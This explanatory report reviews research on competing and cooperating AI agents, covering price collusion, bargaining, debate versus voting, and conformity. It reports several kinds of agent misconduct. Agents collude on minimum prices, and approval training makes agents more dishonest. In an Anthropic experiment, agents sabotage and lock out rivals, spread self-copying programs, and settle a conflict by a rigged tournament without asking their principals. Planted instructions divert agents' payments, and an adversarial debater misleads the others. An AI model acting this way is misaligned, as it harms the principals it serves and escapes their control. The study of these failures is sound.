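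A regulator who finds collusion may still have no case, because competition law generally requires an agreement, as Lee explains. The minimum prices that Anthropic's agents negotiated look like an agreement, although no person made it or perhaps even knew of it. When the agents only watched the public board, there was no agreement, even if buyers paid just as much. Fish and colleagues quote the economist Timo Klein's warning that such cases may be very hard to prosecute, because a business may not know what strategy its software has learned.

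Officials have begun to reject ignorance as an excuse. In May 2026, Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department said that "'The model did it' is not compliance", in remarks that Fish and colleagues cite. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) suggests that regulators may need to examine agents' instructions, reasoning and responses to different price histories, as well as prices and code.

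It is also unclear which seller to hold responsible. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini agents tended to set the high price, but Claude and DeepSeek agents slightly undercut them and earned more. A penalty for raising the price would fall on Gemini's user and miss the sellers that followed and gained the most.

Without waiting for the law, a large buyer could stop showing sellers each other's past bids, or combine its monthly laptop orders into one a year. If a seller values a dollar of profit next month at 97 cents today, it values a dollar next year at about 69 cents. That is barely above the 67 cents that three sellers need to keep the price high, and below the 75 cents that four would need. But combining orders assumes that sellers weigh later profits against earlier ones, and GPT-4 agents hardly changed their prices when Fish and colleagues told them to weigh profits this way.

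## Deception, unequal bargains and sabotage between competing agents

Sellers' agents that keep prices high together harm a buyer by competing too little, but agents that compete hard can also do harm. When a firm invites bids to supply it with laptops, a seller's agent could win by describing its laptops falsely, finding out the most the firm would pay, or damaging a rival's work, rather than by making the best offer.

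### Training agents to win approval

An agent can learn to deceive without being told to. If a company trains its agent on whatever customers respond to, and customers respond to some false claims, the agent may start making more such claims.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested this with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and twenty simulated people each chose the one they preferred. GPT-4o-mini played all twenty, with different personalities.

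El and Zou kept only the message the majority chose, along with the reasoning the model had written before it. They then adjusted the model to make that text more probable. In a second version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict what each audience member had thought of the two messages. They instructed the models to stay truthful and keep to the source material.

The table shows the results of text feedback. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's, so 50% would mean no improvement. GPT-4o judged which messages were false or misleading.

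| Setting | Model | Win rate after training | False or misleading messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Both models also used more populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often on social media. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. One post put the death toll of a bombing at 80, when the article reported at least 78.

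The relative increases sound more dramatic than the figures in the table. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose by 189%, but from a low starting point. The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* also pairs results from different models, putting Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share beside Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation.

Several of the changes could be due to chance. For example, Llama wrote about 23 misleading pitches for 1,024 test products before training and about 27 after. If we treat the messages before and after training as separate samples, only Qwen's rise on social media is clearly too large to be chance. Llama's fall is the next most convincing change in the table.

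The direction of the changes is better evidence than their size. The rate of harmful messages rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, although the types overlap, since a single campaign statement can be both populist and false.

Deception also explains little of the rise in sales wins. Llama's win rate rose by 5.9 percentage points, while its share of misleading pitches rose by 0.3 points. Even if every extra misleading pitch had turned a loss into a win, they would account for only 0.3 of the 5.9 points. The misleading pitches look like a by-product of training for approval, so a company could probably discard them and keep most of the gain. El and Zou suggest checking for deception during training, but they warn that no set of checks will catch every kind.

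### Would real customers reward the same claims?

A simulated audience's preferences could differ from people's, so El and Zou repeated one comparison with human participants. They preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the simulated audience's rate. The simulated audience, GPT-4o-mini, was therefore a good guide to which descriptions people find persuasive, at least for electronics.

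Real customers might not teach an agent to make things up. The simulated audience saw only the messages, so the agent faced no penalty for inventing details. A real customer who buys a case described as silicone can return it and leave a bad review if it isn't. El and Zou acknowledge that real users have outside knowledge and may punish fabrication.

Voters and social media readers have fewer chances to discover that a claim was false. The simulation may therefore be closer to reality for elections and social media, but the human test did not cover either setting.

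The firm's own agent may read the sellers' pitches, in which case an audience of language models is close to the real one, as El and Zou point out.

This training also involved little rivalry, since each model's message competed with another message from the same model. A seller with no competitors would put the same pressure on its agent if it tested its adverts and kept the popular ones. The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can increase falsehood when the audience cannot check the claims, but it is weaker evidence about markets.

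Training for profit seems to have a similar effect. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) rewarded bargaining agents for the money they made, and the agents got better deals but became more dishonest. When the researchers trained buyers and sellers together, the agents bargained aggressively in a way that favoured sellers, and their combined gains were smaller than those of untrained agents.

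### When the seller learns the buyer's limit

An agent can also gain an advantage from something true. Suppose a laptop costs the seller $700 and the firm would pay at most $1,000. Any price in between leaves both sides better off, and the $300 gap is the surplus they have to divide. Huang and colleagues measure the seller's share as

I = (p − c) / (m − c),

where p is the price, c is the seller's cost and m is the buyer's limit. At $850, the share is 0.5.

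Now suppose the seller can make only one offer, which the firm must accept or refuse. If the seller knows only that the limit lies somewhere between $700 and $1,000, with every value equally likely, its expected profit is

(p − 700) × (1,000 − p) / 300.

The seller's expected profit at price p is the profit on a sale multiplied by the chance that the firm's limit is at least p. This is highest at $850, so the firm pays $150 less than its $1,000 limit. A seller that knows the limit can ask for $999, and the firm still gains a dollar by accepting. The leaked limit costs the firm $149 per laptop, or $29,800 on 200 laptops.

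A leak can also allow a sale that would otherwise fail. If the firm's limit were $800, it would refuse $850 and both sides would get nothing, but an informed seller would ask for $799. Averaged over all possible limits, the leak raises the combined gain from $112.50 to $150 per laptop, but the buyer's part falls from $37.50 to almost nothing. A study that counts only completed deals or total gains could therefore report an improvement even though buyers do worse on average.

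Researchers studied how language models bargain before they tested this advantage. In *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2024) had agents play the stakeholders in a set of negotiation games. El and Zou count it among studies of agents' strategic reasoning and how easily others could manipulate them.

Huang and colleagues tested how leaking a purchaser's price limit to a supplier affects their negotiation. The two had ten rounds to agree on a price, and the supplier always spoke first. In one version the supplier's cost was 40 and the purchaser's limit was 120, and in the other they were 70 and 150. Some suppliers received no extra information, some received a vague hint that the purchase was urgent, and some received confirmation that it was urgent and that no other supplier was available. The best-informed suppliers also learned the limit.

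The supplier's share was highest when it knew the limit, reaching 0.56 in the first version and 0.68 in the second. These shares put the price 4.80 and 14.40 above an even split, far less than the almost 40 that a supplier could have gained by fully exploiting its knowledge.

Partial information had inconsistent effects. The vague hint slightly lowered the supplier's share in one version and raised it in the other. Huang and colleagues also report that agreement nearly disappeared in one version when the supplier had confirmed information about urgency but not the limit. This drop is hard to assess because each condition had only three runs and the chart of agreements does not show which runs belong to which condition.

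### Knowing more and getting less

A larger test had the opposite result. Miceli-Barone and colleagues gave five models 80 negotiations in each of four conditions, over cheap goods such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. For up to six rounds, the buyer and seller each named a price and sent a message at the same time. Once the buyer's bid reached the seller's price, they traded at the midpoint of the two.

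When both agents knew each other's limits, they split the surplus fairly evenly. When only one knew the other's limit, the agent that knew less got the larger share in every case. The buyer took between 58% of the surplus (with Qwen3.5-9B) and 70% (with Claude Sonnet 4.6) when only the seller knew the other side's limit, and the seller took between 62% and 68% when only the buyer did.

The informed agents tried to use their advantage. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, rated their honesty about their own limits from 0 to 4, where 1 means misleading but technically true and 2 means withholding information without lying. They averaged between 1.0 and 1.3, so they typically misled the other side and seldom revealed their limits. The uninformed agents were slightly too trusting, but the deception didn't benefit the informed agents. The uninformed agents opened with ambitious prices, and the informed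 agents conceded towards those prices.

Opening offers might explain why the two tests had different results. In Huang and colleagues' test, the supplier always made the first offer, so a supplier that knew the other side's limit could start high. In the larger test, neither side could set the starting point alone, and agents seem to have opened with bolder prices when they didn't know the other's limit.

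*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. The agents in the study worked out the other side's preferences early and accurately, but this did not reliably get them better deals. Opening offers largely shaped the final agreements. A firm should still keep its limit private, because agents trained for profit may learn to exploit it.

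### A better agent and a loss that few noticed

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested how AI agents bargain over people's real belongings. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees each received $100 and let Claude agents buy and sell for them. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to trade and at what price, and nobody could step in once trading began.

Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. People carried out the deals from only one all-Opus run, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

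People whose agents used the better model, Opus, got better prices and completed about two more deals each than people whose agents used Haiku. Comparing the same items across runs, Anthropic estimates that Opus sellers received $2.68 more per item and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The average price was $20.05, so using Haiku cost sellers about 13% of that on each trade and buyers about 12%. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

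The estimates may overstate the effect of bargaining skill, because Opus agents might also have been better at finding good opportunities, but the person paying loses the same amount either way.

The participants barely noticed the difference between Opus and Haiku agents. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 their results with Haiku.

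That comparison could easily have missed a real preference, because the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 of the 28 had chosen the same model. A couple of dollars on a used item is also easy to overlook. But the participants could compare their results from all four runs, which a customer normally can't do, so a firm whose agent overpaid by 12% on every laptop would see only the deals it got.

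Telling an agent to bargain aggressively did not help much. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, almost entirely because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. Aggressive buyers did not pay less.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) covers 9,840 negotiations between nine models. How patient the agents were told to be had the strongest influence on how they divided the surplus. They reached agreement 98.9% of the time but took about three rounds, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. Delay reduced the surplus, and the extra rounds used up between 21% and 34% of what the agents could have shared. A principal can therefore lose money to slow bargaining even if its agent gets a fair share of what remains.

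### Quick offers and false awards

A buyer's agent can also lose money before any haggling starts, by comparing offers poorly. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, examines this in a simulated market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each represented by an agent. Customers want particular dishes from a restaurant or services from a contractor. A customer gains the value of the order minus its price, but an order that misses any requirement has no value, so the customer loses the full price.

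The best agents came close to the ideal result when the researchers gave them the three best-matching businesses. With an ordinary search, going from 3 results to 100 reduced customers' gains by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw.

The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. They chose it 60% to 100% of the time, and in many cases they almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10- to 30-fold, though it was only 4.5-fold in the least biased case.

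A customer loses nothing when its agent takes the first of several equally good offers. But a seller that learns of this habit has more reason to answer quickly than to lower its price. The firm buying laptops could protect itself by holding all bids until a deadline and showing them to its agent together.

Bansal and colleagues also had some businesses add invented awards, fabricated reviews and false warnings about competitors to their descriptions, or plant instructions aimed at customers' agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models were vulnerable to several of them, and planted instructions often led them to send every payment to the dishonest business.

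Training a seller's agent on the choices of easily fooled buyers would reward false claims, which might not happen if the buyers were sceptical. El and Zou's results could therefore differ with another model as the audience.

### Three agents and one program

Agents with incompatible goals may not bargain at all. In August 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment in which three copies of the same model each had to move the same program from Python to a different language. The copies did not know about one another at first. They worked on the same machine for four hours, with enough control over it to undo one another's work. Anthropic ran the experiment after seeing similar behaviour in real use, with 120 episodes for each model it tested.

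No outcome could satisfy all three sets of instructions, but none of them called for hostility. The agents quickly decided that someone was deliberately obstructing them, and began to protect their own work and sabotage each other's. They shut down each other's programs, locked each other out of the machine and disguised their own software, sometimes as another agent's. Some of the harmful programs could copy themselves.

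One agent running Mythos Preview recognised that locking the others out might harm "real colleagues", but still considered it because an endless fight could make the program unusable. The agent might have left a conflict between people's instructions for those people to resolve.

Anthropic sorted the endings into four types: one agent won by force, usually by taking away the others' access; all but one gave up; all three agreed to a truce; or time ran out with the fight unsettled. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or ran out of time, whereas 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many successful truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful programs, explained how the conflict had arisen and asked for a human to step in.

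The 98% figure describes how the episodes ended and doesn't measure the damage the agents did before then. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force and later reversed its actions. If the program had been running a firm's website, customers could have lost access before the reversal. The figure also comes from repeating a single situation many times, so it may not hold when agents have less time or less control over the machine.

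A truce could also favour one side. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a tournament to see which language performed best. The agent assigned to Rust, a language designed for speed, looked for tests that would seem neutral but that it would probably win. It privately called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". The other two accepted defeat and abandoned their instructions.

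The tournament was much less destructive than sabotage, but the agents used it to settle a question they had no authority to settle. One agent influenced the result by choosing the test, and two principals lost what they had asked for without being consulted. Pausing the work and asking the principals would have avoided both problems.

### Does greater capability reduce conflict?

Mythos 5's truces suggest that conflict might ease as models improve, which Hammond and colleagues did not expect. Anthropic's other newer models also did better than Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. When episodes with Opus 4.8 or the Mythos models settled, they mostly did so within two hours.

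Newer models are also harder to deceive. In another test, Anthropic had an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that any scout might be unreliable, so it could identify the liar only by noticing contradictions between the reports. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

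But skill helps an agent attack as well as defend itself. The Mythos models often succeeded in locking the other agents out before they made peace, and Anthropic concludes that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly. In *Project Deal*, part of what Opus users gained came from people with weaker agents. Opus sellers received an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, though the items were not necessarily the same.

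General capability may not be the best guide to how an agent will behave. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that which company made a model was a more reliable predictor of who would gain from a negotiation than the model's capability rank. Differences in training could explain this. Anthropic attributes the worst escalation in its experiment to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failing to consider the other agents' goals, which is a different weakness from poor programming.

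The gap in skill between agents may matter more than their overall skill. A buyer has less to fear from a seller's skilled agent if its own agent is equally skilled. The truces were also easier to reach because all three agents ran the same model, so when one proposed peace, the other two were likely to favour it. If one Mythos 5 agent restored access to two Opus 4.6 agents that kept fighting, it might lose. Repeating the experiment with different models on the same machine would show how far the 98% depends on each agent facing copies of itself.

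## When debate among equals improves an answer and when it produces conformity

Agents can mislead one another even when none of them gains from it. Suppose the firm buying laptops asks five agents which of two models will last longer, and all five are trying to answer correctly. The firm could count their answers immediately or let them discuss the question first. Discussion can help an agent notice its mistake, but it can also persuade an agent that was right to change its answer.

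### How the procedure works

Most debates of this kind follow a procedure that Du, Li and colleagues set out in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Several copies of a model answer a question independently. A program then shows each copy the others' answers and reasoning and asks for an updated answer. After a fixed number of rounds, a majority vote typically settles any remaining disagreement.

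In one of their examples, two agents had to work out how many gems are in a chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent guessed the number of rubies and got 225 gems. The other worked out 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a correct total of 595. After reading this, the first agent corrected its ruby count but miscounted the emeralds and got 560. A round later it accepted 595.

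Du and colleagues ran most of their tests with three copies of GPT-3.5 and two rounds of debate. On arithmetic problems, a single agent was right 67.0% of the time, a vote among three agents 69.0%, and a debate 81.8%. On school maths problems, the figures were 77%, 81% and 85%. In some cases every agent began with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which a vote on their first answers could not have done.

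Debate also helped on a task where voting is impractical because the agents' texts rarely match. When agents wrote short biographies of computer scientists, debate raised accuracy from 66.0% to 73.8%.

These early gains are uncertain. Each maths test had only 100 problems, and the four-point advantage over voting on school maths is within the margin of error. A debate also produced at least six answers per problem, while the vote used three. The arithmetic gain is more convincing, because a single agent that reviewed its own work reached only 72.1%.

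Du and colleagues found the agents rather "agreeable". Debates usually ended in agreement, and when the agents agreed on a wrong answer, they confidently affirmed it.

### Why a vote helps without any discussion

A majority vote can be right more often than the individual agents if they err independently. When each agent is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time with three agents and 83.7% with five.

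Shared errors remove much of the gain. Suppose the agents all rely on the same misleading review, which makes them all wrong on a fifth of the questions. An agent that is right 70% of the time overall must then be right on 87.5% of the other questions.

| Number of voters | All errors independent | All voters wrong on the same fifth of questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% |
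| 5 | 83.7% | 78.7% |
| Very many | Close to 100% | Close to 80% |

When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority if it gets more votes than any other. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) proves a lower bound on how often the right answer wins. If each voter picks the right answer 40% of the time and each of three wrong answers 20% of the time, the bound implies that 1,000 independent voters choose correctly at least 99% of the time.

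By the same arithmetic, a majority vote is less accurate than a single member when each member is wrong more often than right. If five agents choose between two laptops and each is right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 31.7% of the time.

### A model in which talking changes nothing on average

To find out what discussion adds to a vote, Choi and colleagues modelled how agents change their minds. Suppose each of five agents puts 7 units of weight on the right answer and 3 on a wrong one, then picks an answer at random in proportion to the weights, so it is right 70% of the time. Each agent then reads all five answers, including its own, and adds one unit to an answer for each agent that gave it.

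If four of the five were right, the weights become 11 and 4, and the agent's chance of being right rises to 73%. If only two were right, the weights become 9 and 6, and the chance falls to 60%.

These changes cancel out on average. Let A be the agent's total weight and p the share on the right answer. If the agent reads n answers, and each is right with probability p on average, the expected new share is

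(pA + pn) / (A + n) = p.

Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. Choi and colleagues describe the weights with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about probabilities. The result holds whenever an agent's belief in the right answer matches the average belief of the agents it reads.

The theorem concerns only each agent's chance of being right, so the accuracy of the group's vote can still change. With weights of 7 and 3, the majority of five is right 83.7% of the time before the discussion and 82.6% after one round. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, each agent is still right 70% of the time, but what it reads affects it much more, and the majority's accuracy falls to 78.0%. The majority does worse after discussion because the agents have all read the same five answers, so their errors are no longer independent.

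The agents in this model respond only to how many others gave each answer, not to the reasons for it. This is pure conformity, in which an agent changes its answer because others hold a different one and not because of their evidence.

### What happened in the experiments

Choi and colleagues then used five copies of a small model to compare debate with voting on seven benchmarks, ranging from arithmetic to medicine. The table gives average accuracy.

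| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Debate in which everyone reads everyone, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| The same, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Debate in which each agent reads only some others, two rounds | 73.3% | 69.9% |
| Debate in which a central agent merges the answers, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

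Voting was more accurate than debate with both models, and it needed fewer answers. Choi and colleagues also report that the agents' average accuracy barely changed from round to round, as the theorem predicts. With a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, voting and the best debates were about equally accurate on both tests they tried.

For the smaller Qwen model, though, arithmetic accounts for voting's whole lead. Voting got 99% of the sums right, compared with 76% for a two-round debate in which all the agents read one another's answers. On the other six benchmarks, both methods averaged about 73%. With Llama, voting also led on those six, by about two points. These results give some support to the claim that debate does harm, but more to the claim that a vote is usually as good as a debate and takes less compute.

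The arithmetic result is surprising even given the theorem. A single Qwen agent got 81.4% of the sums right. If all five agents had copied one chosen at random, they would have matched that figure on average, but after three rounds of debate their vote was right only 67% of the time. The discussion must have made the agents worse at the task in a way that counting answers cannot explain.

It also contradicts the 2023 result, in which debate beat voting on arithmetic by almost 13 points. The studies used different models, different numbers of agents and differently worded instructions. Motger and colleagues count roughly a dozen interacting design decisions in any debate, and warn that comparisons between studies are unreliable when researchers don't state those decisions explicitly.

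### Which changes escape the theorem

The average stays flat because right and wrong answers are equally persuasive in the model. A procedure that makes right answers more persuasive, or harder to abandon, can raise the average.

Choi and colleagues ran debates in which they locked in an agent's answer as soon as it was correct. After five rounds, this raised Qwen's average accuracy from about 71% to 83%. Nobody can do this in practice, because it requires knowing the answers in advance, but it shows how much debate could improve accuracy if agents never gave up a correct answer.

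Two other versions needed no answer key. In one, an agent kept its answer if it had matched the majority in the previous round. In the other, an agent adopted the majority's answer 30% of the time. Both raised the average for a two-round debate from about 73% to about 76%, still slightly below the 76.9% from voting alone. Following the majority helped because the majority was usually right, so a plain vote already captured most of the benefit.

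When agents hold different beliefs, the theorem's condition no longer holds, and a weak agent can gain from reading a stronger one. But Choi and colleagues prove that a group-level measure they call "collective intelligence" still stays constant on average, so one agent's gain can come with another's loss.

### When agents abandon correct answers

Real agents do not have to follow the model, and discussion can lower their average accuracy. Suppose a share a of the agents are right before they talk. Discussion leads a fraction s of these to abandon their answer for a wrong one, and a fraction r of the others to correct theirs. The share that is right afterwards is

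a(1 − s) + (1 − a)r.

Debate raises the share of agents with the right answer only if r/s is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the share that start out right, r is the probability that a wrong agent corrects its answer, and s is the probability that a right agent abandons its answer. If 70% of agents start out right, r must be more than about 2.3 times s. If 90% start out right, it must be more than nine times s. Debate can therefore do more harm when the agents are already good at the task.

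In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), debate always lowered accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The study scored the majority's answer after the agents had exchanged reasons, so debate must have turned more correct majority answers wrong than it corrected. Groups with more strong models than weak ones did not always gain from debate.

On the same benchmark, Choi and colleagues found that a two-round debate raised Qwen's accuracy from 83.0% to 85.7% but lowered Llama's from 78.0% to 72.7%. Whether agents abandon correct answers seems to depend at least as much on the model as on the question.

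The wording of the instructions also matters. Du and colleagues compared asking agents to base an updated answer on the others' opinions with asking them to treat those opinions as additional advice. Agents given the second wording were slower to change their answers and took longer to agree, but they ended up with better answers. A firm that wants a useful debate should therefore avoid telling its agents to reach a consensus quickly.

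### Majorities and experts

An agent conforms, as Huang and colleagues define it, if it is more likely to adopt the majority's view than it would be with the same evidence and no majority. An agent that changes its mind because the other agents offered good evidence is not conforming.

In one of their tests, ten agents assessed a false news story. Seven searched popular outlets, where the story was widespread, and three checked specialist sources, which had corrected it. After five rounds of discussion, a summary agent wrongly called the story true in six of ten runs. Only one run produced a consensus among the agents that it was false.

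Huang and colleagues attribute the errors to conformity, but they had told the seven agents to base their confidence on a source's authority and popularity. Those agents would probably have been wrong without any discussion. If so, they would have outvoted the other three every time, and the discussion may even have helped. A run in which the agents could not read each other's messages would have shown what effect the discussion had.

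Their other test shows more clearly how a single agent changes its mind. A new phone was overheating, and a moderator had to choose between slowing its processor and fixing a software bug. Analysts who had read customer reviews wanted to slow the processor, while engineers had found the bug. Huang and colleagues varied the moderator's initial preference and the size of each side.

When seven analysts faced three engineers, a moderator that first favoured the correct repair chose the wrong one in all four runs. When seven engineers faced three analysts, a moderator that started out wrong switched to the correct repair in three of four runs. The moderator thus switched to the majority's side in seven of eight runs where it had started on the other side, whether the majority was right or wrong.

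Four runs per condition are very few, but the pattern fits Choi and colleagues' finding that following a majority helps when the majority is usually right. The firm can't tell from the agents' agreement alone whether that condition holds.

An expert's title can sway agents much like a majority can, and it did so in the chain of medical agents described earlier. Huang and colleagues count deference as excessive when the title makes a different action look best than the evidence alone would. But no agent in the chain could reply to the clinician, so the test shows the effect of deference, not whether debate would correct it.

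### Social cues in safety decisions

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Amplifies Risk*, tried to separate the effect of social pressure from the effect of evidence. They collected 100 cases in which web sources give both safe and unsafe advice. In one, a database administrator finds an official standard that requires modern encryption and a forum post that recommends an outdated, insecure protocol.

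Mao and colleagues had five agents debate each case over 15 turns. An arbiter then read the debate and the sources and chose a policy. Each case ran in seven versions, which kept the same question and sources but varied the roles, numbers or tones of voice. When the model saw only the sources, it never adopted the unsafe advice. The table shows how often the arbiter adopted it after a debate, with deepseek-chat as the model.

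| Version of the debate | Three agents | Five agents |
|---|---|---|
| Equal status, balanced evidence | 0% | 0% |
| A minority argues for the unsafe advice | 1% | 0% |
| A majority argues for the unsafe advice | 68% | 100% |
| An agent with a senior title argues for the unsafe advice | 14% | 86% |
| An agent with a senior title argues for the safe advice | 0% | 0% |
| The unsafe side sounds certain and the safe side hedges | 33% | 100% |
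| Both sides sound only as certain as their evidence allows | 0% | 6% |

With five agents, the three kinds of pressure raised the rate of unsafe decisions by 72 to 100 percentage points in all four models tested, which included GPT-4o and two Qwen models.

The design makes some of these effects larger than they would be in an ordinary debate. Mao and colleagues instructed the other agents to defer to the one with the senior title, so part of the 86% reflects obedience to that instruction. In the majority version, three of the five agents had the unsafe source, compared with one in the balanced version, so the unsafe side had more arguments in the transcript as well as more supporters. The comparison of tone is better controlled because both versions had two agents on the unsafe side. Changing how certain each side sounded raised unsafe decisions from 6% to 100%.

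The exact percentages are also uncertain. In a separate test of debate length, the arbiter adopted the unsafe advice in 91% of majority cases after one round but only 23% after three, because the program could not read 76% of its decisions after three rounds. The main experiment reports no unreadable decisions. Both sets of results show that social pressure caused unsafe decisions, but at different rates.

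Telling the arbiter to resist peer pressure did not solve the problem, because 81% of its decisions in majority cases became unreadable. Mao and colleagues had more success when the arbiter wrote down a decision based on the sources before it saw the debate. They also removed names, titles and expressions of certainty from the transcript, and let the arbiter change its decision only in response to overlooked evidence. Unsafe decisions then fell to 2% or less in every version.

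Most of the method's benefit came from deciding early. In a further test that removed parts of the method, the worst rate rose from 5% to 16% without the early decision but was 4% without the masking.

In these cases the firm could have skipped the debate, because the arbiter already had all the sources and never adopted unsafe advice when it read them alone. An early decision would be more valuable if the debate could also turn up facts the arbiter didn't have, but these cases were not designed to test that.

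### When talking is worth the risk

The best argument for debate is that it could far outperform a vote. A vote discards a lone agent's answer even if that agent has a proof. If agents recognised a sound argument whenever one of them made it, five agents who are each right 70% of the time would reach the right answer 99.8% of the time (1 − 0.3⁵), compared with 83.7% for a vote. Both figures assume independent errors, and the figure for debate also requires agents to be persuaded by sound arguments but not by bad ones.

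Tasks with checkable answers come closest to meeting that requirement, as results on maths problems in Yu and colleagues' tests of topologies suggested. But debate made Qwen much worse at sums, which are easy to check, so being able to check an argument is not enough. The firm would do better to give the agents a checking tool, such as a program that runs the engineers' software on both laptops.

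Debate can also help when a task has no single answer to vote on, as the biographies suggested, but it doesn't always. Choi and colleagues saw little change in the quality of news summaries over three rounds.

Mixing different models should reduce shared errors, though this helps a vote as well as a debate. Du and colleagues had ChatGPT debate Bard, an early Google chatbot, on 20 maths problems. Alone, ChatGPT solved 14 and Bard 11, and together they solved 17. In one case both began with a wrong answer, and ChatGPT found the right one after reading Bard's mistaken reasoning, which a vote could not have achieved. But a gain of three problems over ChatGPT alone could easily be chance.

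Giving copies of the same model different roles is an easier way to vary their answers. When Du and colleagues told agents to act as a professor, a doctor and a mathematician, a debate's score on a general knowledge test rose from 71.1% to 74.2%. When Choi and colleagues gave agents roles suited to each subject, the best debate scored higher than a vote on medical questions (84.2% against 82.4%) but lower on school maths (89.0% against 93.7%). Roles may help agents consider different aspects of a medical case, but help less with a calculation that every role should do the same way.

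Stated confidence could help too, if it were accurate. When independent voters choose between two options, the best weight for each vote is the logarithm of the voter's odds of being right. An agent that is right 90% of the time should get a weight of ln 9, or 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time should get 0.41. The first agent should therefore outvote five agents of the second kind, whose weights add up to 2.03. But if the first agent is right much less often than it claims, its vote gets far too much weight and can wrongly override the others.

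Du and colleagues found that copies of GPT-3.5 reported high confidence even when they gave conflicting answers, so their stated confidence was unreliable. How easily a copy changed its answer was more informative. The copies readily changed their answers on facts they disagreed about, but resisted changing an answer they had all given. This resistance helps when the shared answer is right, but it would also make a shared misconception harder to correct.

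A firm can test whether debate helps its own agents without settling these questions in general. The agents answer independently before they debate, so the firm can count those answers as votes and compare them with the votes after the discussion, without any extra runs. If it does this for past purchases whose results it knows, it can see how many mistakes the agents correct and how many correct answers they abandon.

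## What one dishonest participant does to a debate

When the firm's agents discuss which laptop will last longer, one of them may secretly be working for a supplier. It answers questions and replies to the other agents' arguments, but always argues for the supplier's laptop. Its messages contain no commands, so a filter that looks for commands would not catch them.

A dishonest participant in a debate has to persuade agents that have already worked on the question, whereas a corrupted message in a chain of work does damage because the next agent accepts it without checking. Persuasion can work because honest agents are willing to change their answers, which also allows debate to correct mistakes. Refusing to change their answers would protect them from the dishonest participant but also prevent them from learning from each other.

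### The first measurements, in 2024

In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) had three copies of a model answer multiple-choice questions over three rounds and then vote. The copies answered independently in the first round. The researchers made one copy an adversary by giving it a wrong answer, telling it to convince the others, and reminding it every round to keep that answer.

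The study measured accuracy and agreement, the average share of the other agents that gave the same answer as the adversary. If accuracy falls while agreement rises, the adversary is persuading the others. The table compares results from the first and third rounds on TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model and test | Honest agents' accuracy | Accuracy of the vote | Agreement with the adversary |
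|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, TruthfulQA | 55.5% → 28.3% | 47.2% → 21.6% | 22.7% → 62.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, MMLU | 61.6% → 33.5% | 55.6% → 26.0% | 32.5% → 60.0% |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 66.6% → 65.3% | 57.4% → 60.0% | 33.6% → 23.2% |
| GPT-4o, MMLU | 85.0% → 83.5% | 81.0% → 75.0% | 33.5% → 23.5% |

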